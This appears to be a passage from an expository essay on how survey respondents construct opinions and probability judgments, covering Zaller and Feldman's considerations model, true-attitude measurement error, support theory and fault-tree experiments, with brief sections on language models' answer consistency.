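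Zaller and Feldman reply that the pilot study did find substantial correlations. They also point out that even the strongest advocates of on-line judgment had found it only in evaluations of people, not in opinions about policy. A voter can keep a running score for a president she sees on television every week, but is unlikely to keep one for every policy a pollster might ask about.

Some researchers may also have found no link between memory and judgment because of how they measured memory. *Does Memory Affect Judgment?* (Moser, 1992) reports that most had counted how much of the original information people could recall. Moser compared this measure with a record of the thoughts people had generated themselves, and only those thoughts were related to their judgments. *Memory strategies mediate the relationships between memory and judgment* also reports that finding the link requires fuller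 measures of memory than Hastie and Park used.

But a correlation between thoughts and answers doesn't show which came first. Someone who has just said that she opposes job guarantees may search for reasons that make her look consistent. The 1987 report acknowledges this in a note. Such justification would help explain why the correlation was so much higher when people gave their reasons afterwards, though in 1992 Zaller and Feldman attributed much of the difference to errors in recording the answers. It cannot explain the correlation of 0.40 in the stop-and-think group, where people made their remarks before answering. However, they had already heard the question, and some may have settled on an answer before they began to talk.

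Another result in the 1987 report fits poorly with the averaging axiom. In the retrospective group, answers about job guarantees correlated at 0.69 between May and June, but the balance of remarks correlated at only 0.45. If people averaged all the considerations they mentioned, that balance should have helped to predict their June answers, since it shows whether the May answer was an easy choice or a narrow one. On job guarantees and government services, the balance added almost nothing to the prediction from the May answer alone.

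The report tentatively concludes that one dominant consideration usually decides a person's answer and that the others they mention carry no weight. The 1992 axioms are consistent with this, because the average of one consideration is that consideration. However, the data would show the same pattern, a stable answer with less stable reasons, if people were remembering a verdict they had already reached.

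The teacher's changed answer is hard to explain by a remembered verdict, because the teacher would have had to replace a firm verdict with its opposite in a month. Rationalization explains where the reasons came from but not why the answer changed. People probably retrieve some answers and construct others, and Zaller and Feldman themselves expect that models of political attitudes will eventually have to include on-line judgment.

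### Strong opinions and extra thought

If context changes answers by bringing considerations to mind, it should have less effect on people with strong opinions, who presumably already have many considerations, mostly on one side. Krosnick and Schuman tested this in *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects* (1988), using 27 experiments in national telephone surveys between 1974 and 1984. After each question, interviewers asked how certain respondents were, how strongly they felt or how important the issue was to them. Overall, these measures did not predict who showed response effects.

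In the abortion questions described earlier, question order did not consistently have a larger effect on people who found the issue difficult. In 1979, it changed support for legal abortion by 10 percentage points among people who were very certain of their views and by 28 points among those who found the issue difficult. In three repetitions, the respective figures were 15 and 18, 8 and 12, and 25 and 22. Krosnick and Schuman attributed the 1979 result to chance.

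A person can feel certain while having considerations on both sides, as the teacher did, who was emphatic both times. Roger Tourangeau and colleagues (1989), whose results Zaller and Feldman report, asked people whether they had mixed feelings about an issue. Among those who did and who also considered the issue very important, question order shifted answers by an average of 19 points. It had no effect on the others. This fits the theory, and it means that a person's confidence in her opinion is a poor guide to whether she would give the same opinion after a different set of questions.

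The theory's clearest failure is that answers were mostly less stable from May to June with the stop-and-think probe, which should have made them more stable by getting people to consult more considerations. Among the least politically aware respondents, the correlation between May and June answers on job guarantees was 0.45 with the probe and 0.68 without it. The comparison is unfair, because only the group without the probe could say that they had no interest in an issue. In that group, 38% of the least aware respondents gave no opinion, compared with 4% in the other, so the correlation without the probe left out many people with weak opinions.

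Extra thought may also do harm. In experiments, Timothy Wilson and colleagues found that when people explain the reasons for an attitude, their reports of it become worse at predicting other things about them, such as their behavior. Wilson thinks this happens because explaining brings to mind reasons that are easy to put into words, at the expense of feelings. Zaller and Feldman accept that this could explain their own result, which was the opposite of what they had predicted.

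Constructed attitudes are probably only part of public opinion. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) revisits his earlier book and still thinks the core of its theory works. But he now thinks the theory applies mainly to positions that people adopt from political leaders and repeat in surveys. It leaves out attitudes that leaders cannot easily change and that respondents may not be able to articulate, such as racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes, which he says have mattered in American history. Converse's data contain another exception, since people's party loyalties were far more stable than their opinions on any policy.

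### What lasts, and whether probabilities work the same way

Zaller and Feldman argue that people construct an answer when asked, using considerations they already hold. When Ruth tells the interviewer that she wants less spending, she forms that answer in response to his question and may never use it again. Her six considerations existed before the call and will remain after it. New experiences can add to them or change their strengths, which is how Zaller and Feldman understand a real change of opinion.

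When no question about schools comes first, Ruth will favour more spending 40% of the time, however often interviewers ask. Each answer is partly chance, but that percentage also lasts, as long as the considerations that produce it do. The 1987 report acknowledges that the average of a person's considerations would look statistically just like the stable "true attitude" that other researchers estimate from noisy answers. So the dispute is partly about whether to call such an average an attitude when the person has never worked it out.

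Many probabilities seem to fit the same division. A few need no construction, because anyone who knows that Paris is the capital of France can retrieve that fact. But hardly anyone has stored a probability that Lisbon gets more rain in a year than London. People may remember a wet week in Portugal or a joke about English weather, and they could construct a number from whichever memories come to mind. Some psychologists have based models of probability judgment on this kind of sampling from memory.

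Krosnick and Schuman have some evidence that context affects factual beliefs too. In 1982, interviewers asked Americans whether the country's oil would run out in about 15 years or still be plentiful in 25. Among people who were very certain of their answer, 8% said it would run out when that option came first and 17% when it came last. Among the less certain, the figures were 29% and 47%. The effect in percentage points was twice as large for the less certain, but the odds of choosing that option rose by a factor of a little over two in both groups. The experiment does not show that different considerations came to mind, because some respondents may just have picked the option they had heard most recently. Respondents also chose between two predictions rather than giving a probability.

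Language models that reason before answering are partly similar. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, a model's probabilities depended partly on the reasoning it happened to write first. The model's training had not changed between answers, much as Ruth's considerations had not, but a different selection of reasons led to a different number. Sampling does not explain every shift in models' answers, though, since chance played no part in the shifts that Kim and Kang found.

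Factual claims also differ from political opinions in what counts as a mistake. No fact settles whether Ruth should care more about the school or about taxes, so neither of her answers has to be a mistake. But whether Lisbon is rainier than London is a matter of fact. Someone who has six pieces of evidence and answers from only two is ignoring information she ought to use, and her credence may differ from the probability that all her evidence supports.

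Averaging is also a poor way to combine evidence. Suppose a claim starts out with a probability of 50%, and each of two independent witnesses would by herself raise it to 80%. Averaging the two gives 80%. But each witness multiplies the odds by four, so together they bring the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. A person who averaged might therefore be underconfident even if they gave the same answer every time.

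## Stable attitudes behind noisy answers

Ruth's changing answers also fit a more traditional view, on which she has a settled opinion about government spending and the interviews record it badly. The true-attitude model treats each answer as a stable attitude plus an error:

answer = attitude + error

Suppose Ruth's attitude is 3.6 on a seven-point scale. She must pick a whole number, and whether she says 3 or 4 may depend on how she reads the word "services" that day. The model assumes that such errors average out to zero, and that her error in one interview is unrelated to her attitude and to her error in the next.

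Reliability is the share of the variance in answers that comes from differences in attitudes. If attitudes have a variance of 2 across the population and errors have a variance of 3, reliability is 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4. When nobody's attitude changes, answers from two interviews also correlate at 0.4, because attitudes are all the two sets of answers have in common. Reliability describes a population, because it depends on how much attitudes differ between people. If everyone in a town held exactly the same firm view on taxes, attitudes would have no variance and reliability would be zero, however small the errors were.

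### Telling error from change

With only two interviews, researchers can't separate error from real changes of opinion. A correlation of 0.4 between the two sets of answers could mean that attitudes never change and reliability is 0.4, or that reliability is 0.8 and the underlying attitudes correlate at only 0.5. A third interview helps because change accumulates over time, while the third answer contains no more error than the second.

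The sociologist David Heise published a simple version of this correction in 1969. Write *r*₁₂ for the correlation between the first and second answers, and so on. If reliability is the same in every interview and each change of attitude is unrelated to earlier ones,

reliability = *r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃ / *r*₁₃.

If answers correlate at 0.4 between neighbouring interviews and at 0.32 between the first and third, their reliability is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5, and the underlying attitudes correlate at 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 over each interval. If answers from the first and third interviews also correlate at 0.4, reliability is 0.4 and the attitudes did not change.

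Converse's panel looked like the second case. *Nonattitudes* (Smith 1981) reports that answers two years apart correlated at 0.3 to 0.5, and answers four years apart typically correlated just as highly. Converse concluded that many people were answering at random. *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (Achen 1975) applies a similar correction to the same panel and attributes nearly all the inconsistency to vague questions.

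Achen acknowledged that his assumptions were probably not quite true. Someone who strongly agrees with a statement can only err toward the middle of the scale, so errors are not independent of attitudes. To test whether this mattered, he merged the answers into three categories, which should have made the problem worse, but the results were virtually identical. He also found only slight differences in the size of errors between kinds of respondents, as one would expect if the questions caused the errors.

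Converse and Achen could both fit the data because three interviews are too few to distinguish their explanations. For example, three interviews could not separate the following two populations on a yes/no question where opinion is evenly split. In the first, as in the earlier illustration of Converse's model, 30% of people have fixed opinions and 70% toss coins. In the second, each person leans toward one side and chooses it 77% of the time.

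| Number of interviews | Same answer every time: 30% fixed, 70% tossing coins | Same answer every time: everyone leans 77% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 48% | 48% |
| 4 | 39% | 36% |
| 5 | 34% | 28% |

The populations differ only from the fourth interview onwards, so Converse's near-perfect fit on the question about government and private business, which came from three interviews, is weaker evidence of random answering than it first appears. Jennifer Hill and Hanspeter Kriesi later analysed a panel with four interviews. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, describe Hill and Kriesi's results as more consistent with Converse and Zaller than with measurement error.

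Some people do answer without having an attitude. Smith describes a 1978 experiment in which people placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. When the question offered "don't know" as an option, the share choosing it rose from 4.7% to 22.4%. In an earlier study by Farber, between 14% and 47% of people who could not define a term in a question gave an opinion on it anyway. But Smith points out that Converse's descriptions of non-attitudes also seem to cover people who understand a question, have never considered it, and sincerely form a view on the spot. Those people have constructed attitudes, and grouping them with people who guess is misleading.

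### Averaging many questions

Researchers can also reduce error by asking several questions about the same subject and averaging the answers. If each of *k* questions measures the same attitude with reliability *r*, and their errors are independent, the reliability of the average is given by the Spearman-Brown formula:

*k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

If one question has a reliability of 0.4, the average of ten has a reliability of 4/(1 + 3.6), or about 0.87. Each person's attitude is the same in all ten answers, so averaging leaves its variance at 2, while the variance of the error falls from 3 to 0.3. The attitude's share of the total variance is then 2/2.3, or about 0.87.

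Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, used this method to defend the American voter. They averaged people's answers to many questions on broad subjects, such as the government's role in the economy. The averages were much more stable than single answers and could approach the stability of party identification, which typically correlates at 0.75 to 0.85 between interviews in these panels. The averages also predicted presidential votes much better than single answers did, approaching the predictive power of party identification. On this evidence, people who seem to change their minds about every policy may still have stable opinions that influence how they vote.

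Freeder and colleagues repeated the analysis with the same 25 economic questions, which 534 Americans answered in both 1992 and 1996, but divided the respondents into fifths by general political knowledge. The table gives the correlation between the two years' answers for each fifth. Its last row applies the Spearman-Brown formula to each fifth's single-question correlation.

| Questions averaged | Least informed fifth | Most informed fifth |
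|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| 25, by the formula | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Averaging made both groups' scores more stable, but the least informed people's scores were still far less stable than the formula predicts for 25 measurements of one unchanging attitude. Either their attitudes changed a good deal in four years, or their answers to the 25 questions were only weakly related to each other. The second explanation is plausible, since someone can want higher taxes on the rich without wanting government health insurance.

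### Knowing which positions go together

Earlier researchers tested the true-attitude model by comparing people with more and less general political knowledge. If vague questions cause the instability, both groups should be about equally unstable. The results were mixed, and Freeder and colleagues think this is because general knowledge is the wrong kind of knowledge to measure. They argue that stable opinions depend on knowing what Converse called "what goes with what", meaning which policy positions belong to the left and which to the right.

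They looked for panels in which people had placed themselves and the candidates or parties on each policy scale. A respondent counted as knowing where the two sides stood on an issue if she put the more liberal side to the left of the other in both interviews. In an American panel from 1972 to 1976, four questions covered taxes on the rich, guaranteed jobs, health insurance and aid to minorities. The average of people's own answers correlated at 0.88 over the four years among those who placed the candidates correctly on all four questions, and at 0.36 among those who placed them correctly on none.

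Across six American and British comparisons with four questions each, the corresponding averages were 0.82 and 0.34. In the same comparisons, averaging four questions instead of using one raised the correlation by only 0.18, and hardly raised it for people who had placed nobody correctly.

A low correlation can also arise because people's attitudes are close together, even if their answers contain little noise. People who know where the parties stand hold more extreme views, which raises their correlations. So Freeder and colleagues also measured how far each person's average answer moved between interviews on a seven-point scale, because a difference in spread alone would not change that distance. They found that better-informed people gave less noisy answers. The mean movement was 0.76 points, and their estimates imply that people who placed the parties correctly on four issues moved about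 0.32 points less than people who placed them correctly on none.

People who knew the parties' positions but disagreed with their own party gave unstable answers on most issues, with a few exceptions such as abortion and marijuana. Freeder and colleagues count this against the measurement-error account, because a person who understands the question should give stable answers whether or not she agrees with her party.

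This part of their evidence is less convincing, because they classified people as agreeing or disagreeing by their answers in the first interview. If a Democrat with a liberal attitude gives a conservative answer by mistake, she counts as disagreeing with her party, and she looks unstable when she answers correctly the next time. Measurement error alone would therefore produce some difference between the groups.

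Freeder and colleagues estimate that only 20% to 40% of Americans have stable views on a typical economic issue. Even those views may not be stored attitudes. A person who knows her party's position may construct her answer from scratch in every interview and still give the same one, because the party's position is always the first thing she thinks of. But party loyalty may not be the main influence everywhere. In research that Michigan State University publicised in 2023, the strength of people's party identification predicted stable positions in the Netherlands but not in the United States, while identifying with an ideology mattered more consistently.

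### What a stable average measures

A stable average is not necessarily an attitude the person held before the interview. Ruth's six considerations average −0.17, so if she reported the strength of her view on a scale, a statistician could describe her answers perfectly as a true attitude of −0.17 plus random error. But no pair of her considerations gives that figure, and her actual views range from −2 to +2.

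The psychological test theory behind the model allows for this because it defines a person's "true score" as the average her answers would approach if she could answer endlessly without remembering earlier attempts. Even someone who answers by tossing a coin has a true score, halfway between yes and no. The average will be stable as long as the process producing the answers stays the same, so we learn little about that process from finding a stable average.

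Freeder and colleagues model a person's answer as her true attitude plus noise from measurement error, from chance differences in which considerations come to mind, and from not knowing which positions go together. Averaging more questions can reduce all three kinds of noise, so the gain in stability does not show that measurement error caused the instability. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018) avoid this problem by using "instability" to cover both measurement error and non-attitudes.

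Averaging different questions may also remove part of what the researcher wanted to measure. In the 1972–76 panel, the correlation over time was 0.43 for one question and 0.50, 0.56 and 0.61 for averages of two, three and four. A simple breakdown of the variance in a typical answer reproduces all four figures:

- 15% comes from a general economic outlook that affects every question.
- 28% comes from a stable view on the particular policy.
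- 57% is random.

Real changes of opinion could also have lowered the correlations, so this breakdown is only one possibility. If it is right, averaging more questions shrinks the policy-specific part as quickly as the random part and leaves mainly the general outlook. Even a perfect measure of that outlook would explain only about a third of the variance in people's stable views on guaranteed jobs. Ansolabehere and colleagues' stable averages are therefore good evidence that people have broad economic outlooks, but weaker evidence that they have a definite opinion on any one policy.

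Averaging also preserves any error that recurs in every answer. Suppose ten questions all ask whether people agree with a liberal statement, and some people tend to agree with whatever they hear. Say the variance in each answer is 4 from attitudes, 2 from this habit and 4 from random error. Averaging the ten answers cuts the random variance to 0.4 but leaves the rest unchanged. The average is then highly repeatable, with a reliability of 6/6.4 (about 0.94), but attitudes account for only 4/6.4 (about 0.63) of its variance.

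Achen's analysis was partly protected against this habit because respondents had to agree with one statement and disagree with the other to give liberal answers to both civil rights questions in Converse's panel. After Achen corrected for error, the answers to these two questions were among the most strongly correlated in the data.

### Evidence that could separate the models

Zaller and Feldman complain that although "error" makes up half or more of the variance in typical survey answers, nobody has explained what it consists of. Achen attributes it to vague wording. If he is right, the same vague question should produce similar instability in anyone who answers it. But politicians and other political elites give much more stable answers than the public does, even to identical questions. A defender of the true-attitude model can reasonably reply that the wording is less vague to people who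 know politics well, but this attributes part of the error to the respondent.

Rewriting the questions would be a more direct test. An interviewer could name a programme and its cost instead of asking about "services". If Ruth's answers changed because she understood "services" differently each time, the new wording should make them more stable. It should make less difference if they changed because she is torn between schools and taxes.

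Researchers could also try to change which considerations come to mind, for example by asking about schools first. Ruth might then favour more spending 70% of the time, compared with 40% otherwise. Purely random error around a stable attitude would not shift her average like this. The shift could still be an error, though, because the earlier question might bias her report without changing her attitude.

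To answer that objection, researchers need evidence about people's considerations that doesn't come from the shifted answers. They could record each person's considerations in one interview, then randomly vary the preceding questions in a later one. The considerations model predicts that people with reasons on both sides will shift most, and toward the side whose reasons the earlier question brought to mind. Tourangeau and colleagues found that question order affected only people who had mixed feelings about an issue they considered very important, which fits the first prediction. A general bias in reporting would not explain why other people were unaffected.

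Each model may also be right about some people. A panel with five or more interviews could help identify people who almost always give the same answer, and researchers could then check whether a question about schools shifts their answers less than everyone else's.

### Repeated answers from language models

Some of these experiments are easier with language models. A researcher can ask a model the same question thousands of times without giving it any record of its earlier answers, and can change one feature of the prompt at a time. But the usual measure of reliability doesn't carry over directly, because it compares differences among respondents with random error, and a single model is one respondent. A model's consistency also depends on the temperature setting. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so repeated answers should be practically identical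 whether or not the model has anything like an attitude.

*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) reports how often nine models kept the same answer after changes to a survey question that were not meant to alter its content. These changes included reversing the answer options, replacing words with synonyms and paraphrasing the whole question. The table gives the share of answers that stayed the same after each change for five of the models, all from 2024 or earlier.

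| Model | Options reversed | Synonyms | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 69% | 60% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 71% | 53% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 58% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 32% | 16% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 13% | 2% |

Larger models were generally more consistent, although the small Mistral model did about as well as Gemini. These shares do not measure reliability in the survey sense, because the question changed between the two answers. Separating response effects from chance would also require knowing how often each model changed its answer when the same question was repeated unchanged.

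In a separate experiment, Kreutner and colleagues did repeat identical prompts. They had ten models play 7,530 real participants in an American election survey and rate their feelings toward social groups from 0 to 100. Each model answered the 16 questions in three formats: separately, one after another in the same conversation, and all at once. They ran every combination with three random seeds, which determine the software's random draws, and collected more than 10.8 million answers.

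They then compared the spread of the simulated ratings with the spread of the real ones in groups defined by gender, race and ideology. For Llama-3.3-70B, the average distance between the two was 14.73 points when the model answered the questions separately and 13.56 when it answered them all at once. The reported variation for each figure was at most 0.01. With so many answers, chance had almost no effect on the results, but the format still mattered. Repeating the experiment would reproduce both figures, but it would not show whether the model had a view on anything or which format captured that view better.

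Smolin and Wilder successfully predicted capable models' responses from one hidden number per case, which is better evidence that a single underlying quantity explains a model's answers. A quirk of one prompt could not explain this success, although a bias common to all 16 prompts might. The result also doesn't show that the number existed before the model was prompted. Similarly, someone who knew Ruth's six considerations could predict how often she would support higher school budgets, oppose a tax cut or vote for a new hospital, even if she had never formed an overall view on government spending.

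## How the description of an event changes its judged probability

People often have to construct a probability when asked for one, and the number can depend on how the question describes the event. Under probability theory, two descriptions of the same event must receive the same probability, a requirement called description invariance. Every killer is either an acquaintance of the victim or a stranger, so "death from homicide" and "death from homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" describe the same event. Yet the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Amos Tversky reported in 1997 that people rate the longer description as more likely when they compare it with accidental death. Replacing a general description with a list of its cases is called unpacking. *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) cites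 the 1997 result as evidence that people's judgments are not description invariant.

Gain-loss framing concerns choices rather than probability judgments. In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people that a disease was expected to kill 600. Some chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72% took the certain option. Others chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, and 78% took the gamble. The question supplied every probability, so participants had none to judge. They could believe the same probabilities in both versions and still find 400 certain deaths harder to accept than 200 certain rescues.

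A change in someone's choice is therefore weak evidence that her credence has changed. Someone who reads a list of illnesses may pay more for insurance because she now thinks a hospital stay is more likely, but we could only find that out by asking her how likely she thinks it is.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain violations of description invariance by proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions and not to events. On this theory, a person who considers a description finds some amount of evidence for it, called its support. If s(A) is the support for description A, then

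judged probability of A rather than B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose Clara hears that the morning ferry is not running. The cause must be exactly one of bad weather, a mechanical fault or a crew shortage. The table gives invented values for the support she finds for each description.

| Description of the cause | Support |
|---|---|
| Bad weather | 4 |
| A mechanical fault | 3 |
| A crew shortage | 3 |
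| Something other than bad weather | 4 |
| Something other than a mechanical fault | 5 |
| Something other than a crew shortage | 5 |

Clara's judged probability for bad weather, rather than something else, is 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5. Her judged probability for something other than bad weather is also 0.5. Under this formula, the judged probabilities of two complementary descriptions always sum to 1, because the two fractions have the same denominator and their numerators add up to it.

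Clara's probabilities for the three causes add up to more than 1. She gives a mechanical fault 3/(3 + 5), or 0.375, and a crew shortage the same. With the 0.5 she gives bad weather, the total is 1.25. It is too high because she compares each cause with a vague alternative. Weather and crew have a combined support of 7 when she considers them by name, but only 5 when they are described as "something other than a mechanical fault". This pattern, in which the parts sum to more than the whole, is called subadditivity.

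In the original theory, the support for a list is the sum of the support for its members. If someone asks Clara to compare "a mechanical fault or a crew shortage" with bad weather, the list has a support of 6 and a judged probability of 6/10, up from 0.5 for "something other than bad weather". The judged probability of bad weather drops to 0.4, although she has learned nothing about the weather.

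Rottenstreich and Tversky revised this part of the theory in their 1997 paper because a list often receives less support than the total its members receive separately. If Clara's support for the list is 5, she judges its probability to be 5/9, or about 0.56. The rise from 0.5 to 0.56 is implicit subadditivity, the effect of naming the cases within a single description. Her separate judgments of the two causes still sum to 0.75, and the further rise to 0.75 is explicit subadditivity, the effect of judging the named cases one at a time. Rottenstreich and Tversky suggested that people may merge the members of a list back into one category, or start from one member and add too little for the others.

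*Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment* gives two reasons why naming cases adds support. First, a list may remind people of cases they had forgotten. People asked whether a trial will end without a guilty verdict may think only of an acquittal, but the description "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" reminds them that the jury may fail to agree. Second, mentioning a case may make it more salient even to people who had already thought of it. Both reasons resemble Zaller and Feldman's account of opinions, in which an earlier question about schools brings the local school to mind.

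The theory explains confidence reports without assuming that Clara has a settled credence, but it doesn't rule out that she has one her reports fail to express.

### Causes of death and cars that won't start

Tversky and Koehler tested support theory by asking students how likely it was that a randomly selected death in the United States had a particular cause. One group gave natural causes an average probability of 58%. Another group judged natural causes in three parts, giving 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, which adds up to 73%.

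The larger total was closer to the truth. Mortality statistics that Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) cite in *Facts vs. Fears* imply that disease caused about 92% of all deaths from disease, accidents, suicide and homicide. Unpacking can therefore make people more accurate while making their judgments incoherent, and a violation of description invariance is not enough to tell which of the two numbers is less accurate.

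Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, ran an earlier experiment using fault trees, the diagrams engineers draw to show how a system could fail. Their diagram showed reasons why a car might not start. The full version had six branches, such as the battery and the ignition system, plus a seventh for "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 delays caused by starting failures and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Other participants saw a pruned tree with three of the six branches missing, so anything that belonged to a missing branch should have counted under "all other problems".

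The table gives the average estimates of 93 students who saw the full tree and 29 who saw one pruned version. It also gives those of professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years of experience, 13 of whom saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one.

| Cause | Students, full tree | Students, pruned tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | 41.0% | 48.3% |
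| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | 9.6% | 22.9% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown | 10.8% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown | 24.8% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown | 2.5% | not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 21.5% |

"All other problems" rose only to 14.0%, when it would have risen to 46.8% if the students had fully allowed for the missing branches. Most of the missing share went to the causes still listed. A third group of 26 students saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches. They gave "all other problems" 22.7% when it should have been 61.1%.

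Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, which seems a little harsh. The three missing branches accounted for about 38 percentage points in the mechanics' full tree, and the mechanics who saw the pruned tree moved about 41% of that to "all other problems". The students moved 16%. The difference could be partly chance because there were so few mechanics. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a pruned tree, though they still adjusted too little.

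Every participant's numbers had to sum to 100, so each set of answers looked coherent on its own, and the inconsistency appears only when the groups are compared. Requiring people to distribute 100 points over a list can prevent subadditivity within an answer, but the answer may still depend on the list.

In a second study, pruning the tree lowered people's estimates of the overall probability that a car would fail to start. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting a branch into two made it seem more important.

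Forgetting is one possible explanation. Another is that people were unsure where a cause belonged, and counted a starter problem under the battery because the tree had no better place for it. A third is that they trusted whoever drew the tree to include everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested these explanations by varying the credibility of the cover story and by observing separately how people generated causes and how they categorised them. They concluded that people's failure to think of unlisted causes was a broad threat to the validity of estimates made from fault trees, and that ambiguity about categories could add to the problem.

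### The pull of equal shares

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed a simpler source of error, in which people start by giving every listed option equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know about how likely each one is. Their judgments therefore depend on how the question divides the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence.

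For example, suppose Marco's knowledge of Portugal would justify a 10% probability that Lisbon gets more than 1,000 millimetres of rain next year, but he averages this with the probability each option would get if all were equally likely. When the only options are "more than 1,000" and "1,000 or less", he averages 10% and 50% and answers 30%. If the question splits the lower range into four bands, there are five options, so he averages 10% and 20% and answers 15%.

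Listing these bands is unlikely to remind Marco of rainfall he had forgotten, so forgetting is a poor explanation for the difference. Fox and Clemen found partition dependence with numerical ranges like these as well as with separate events. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but it persisted even among experts in decision analysis, whose work includes eliciting probabilities from other people.

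A pull toward equal shares can also produce subadditivity. Suppose Clara has no idea which of the three causes stopped the ferry, so her knowledge justifies a probability of one in three for each. If someone asks her about each cause separately, every question has two options, "yes" and "no", so equal shares would be 50%. If her answers move halfway from one in three toward 50%, each becomes about 42%, and they total 125%, the same as support theory gave with the earlier values. Totals above 100% therefore don't show that people assign support to descriptions. Random noise in memory could also produce them, as Costello and Watts (2012) argue in *Surprisingly Rational*.

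But a pull toward equal shares cannot explain the whole fault-tree result. The pruned tree had four options, so a student who ignored what she knew about cars and split the probability equally would have given "all other problems" 25%. The students gave it 14%. A pull toward equal shares should have raised that figure, so without that pull they must have thought unlisted causes even rarer, and much rarer than did students who saw those causes listed. People probably both forget unlisted causes and lean toward equal shares.

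### When more detail lowers the judgment

Under support theory, unpacking an event by naming specific cases of it can raise its judged probability or leave it unchanged, but not lower it. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that naming atypical cases did lower the judgment, while naming typical cases had no effect. Rottenstreich had earlier helped to revise support theory.

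Hadjichristidis and colleagues had already found the same pattern with 162 students in Britain and the United States. One of their questions described Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, and asked how likely it was that she "hates some types of pets (as opposed to loving all pets)". Other students estimated how likely it was that she hates "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or that she hates "horses or some other types of pets". All three questions concern the same event, but tarantulas are a typical pet for a child to hate and horses are not.

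Averaged over all the usable questions, the judged probability was 56.2% for the general description, 57.3% for the version with a typical case, and only 44.6% for the version with an atypical case.

Two other groups judged the general description after studying a list of words that contained either the typical or the atypical case. Their averages were 55.1% and 55.0%, close to the 56.2% without a list. Apparently, thinking of horses beforehand was not enough to lower the judgment, and the horses had to be part of the description people judged. The study used only eight questions, and the researchers excluded one because students rated its supposedly atypical case as more typical than its typical one. The size of the drop may therefore depend a good deal on the examples the researchers chose.

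One explanation is that people sometimes average support when they should add it. If hating tarantulas has a support of 8 and hating horses has a support of 2, the sum is 10 but the average is 5. When people average, mentioning horses lowers their judgment even though it adds a way for the statement to be true. In an example Rottenstreich and others reported in 1999, people read about an outspoken, socially conscious woman called Linda and found more support for "Linda is a journalist" than for "Linda is a journalist or a realtor". Adding could not produce this result, because the support for a second possibility can't be negative.

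Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people average when they judge how well a case resembles a description, and add when they estimate how often something happens. In support of this, the odd result disappeared when the question was about a randomly selected American instead of Linda. A revised support theory could use this distinction to predict when people will add and when they will average. Without such a prediction, a theory that allowed both could explain almost any effect of unpacking after the fact.

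Naming specific causes of natural death can raise or lower its judged probability, though the event is the same. Separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to more than the estimate for natural causes as a whole. But in an earlier study by Hadjichristidis and others, a single estimate for "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" was lower than the estimate for "death from a natural cause".

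In *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz report an exception to another of the theory's predictions. Some people judged how likely it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and others judged how likely the reverse was. The average answers summed to less than 1. Unpacking could not have caused this, since neither question contained a list. Perhaps people who know little about either liquid find little evidence for the claim they are judging and forget that they have just as little for the other. The formula requires the two judgments to sum to 1 if both groups find the same support for each claim, so these results suggest that the support itself depends on which claim people are asked to judge.

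### What a description tells the listener

A listener can sometimes learn something from a speaker's choice between logically equivalent descriptions. In one experiment from Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie's *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one until each was half full. They were more likely to hand over the cup that had started full when asked for the "half-empty" cup than when asked for the "half-full" one. If speakers tend to say "half empty" about a cup that used to be full, a listener can reasonably treat the phrase as evidence that the cup was full before.

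This reply applies well to the fault tree. The researchers told participants that the chart showed "major deficiencies" that stop a car from starting. A student who saw only the battery, fuel and engine branches could reasonably infer that the ignition system was not a major cause, since otherwise the chart would have included it. Her lower estimate for unlisted causes would follow from evidence about cars, although that evidence was misleading because the researchers had deliberately removed branches. On this interpretation, students with different trees had different evidence, so giving different probabilities did not violate description invariance.

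The inference is less reasonable for the mechanics. Those who saw the full tree attributed about a quarter of starting failures to the ignition system. The other mechanics presumably knew from experience how often ignition systems fail, so a psychologist's chart should not have changed their estimates much.

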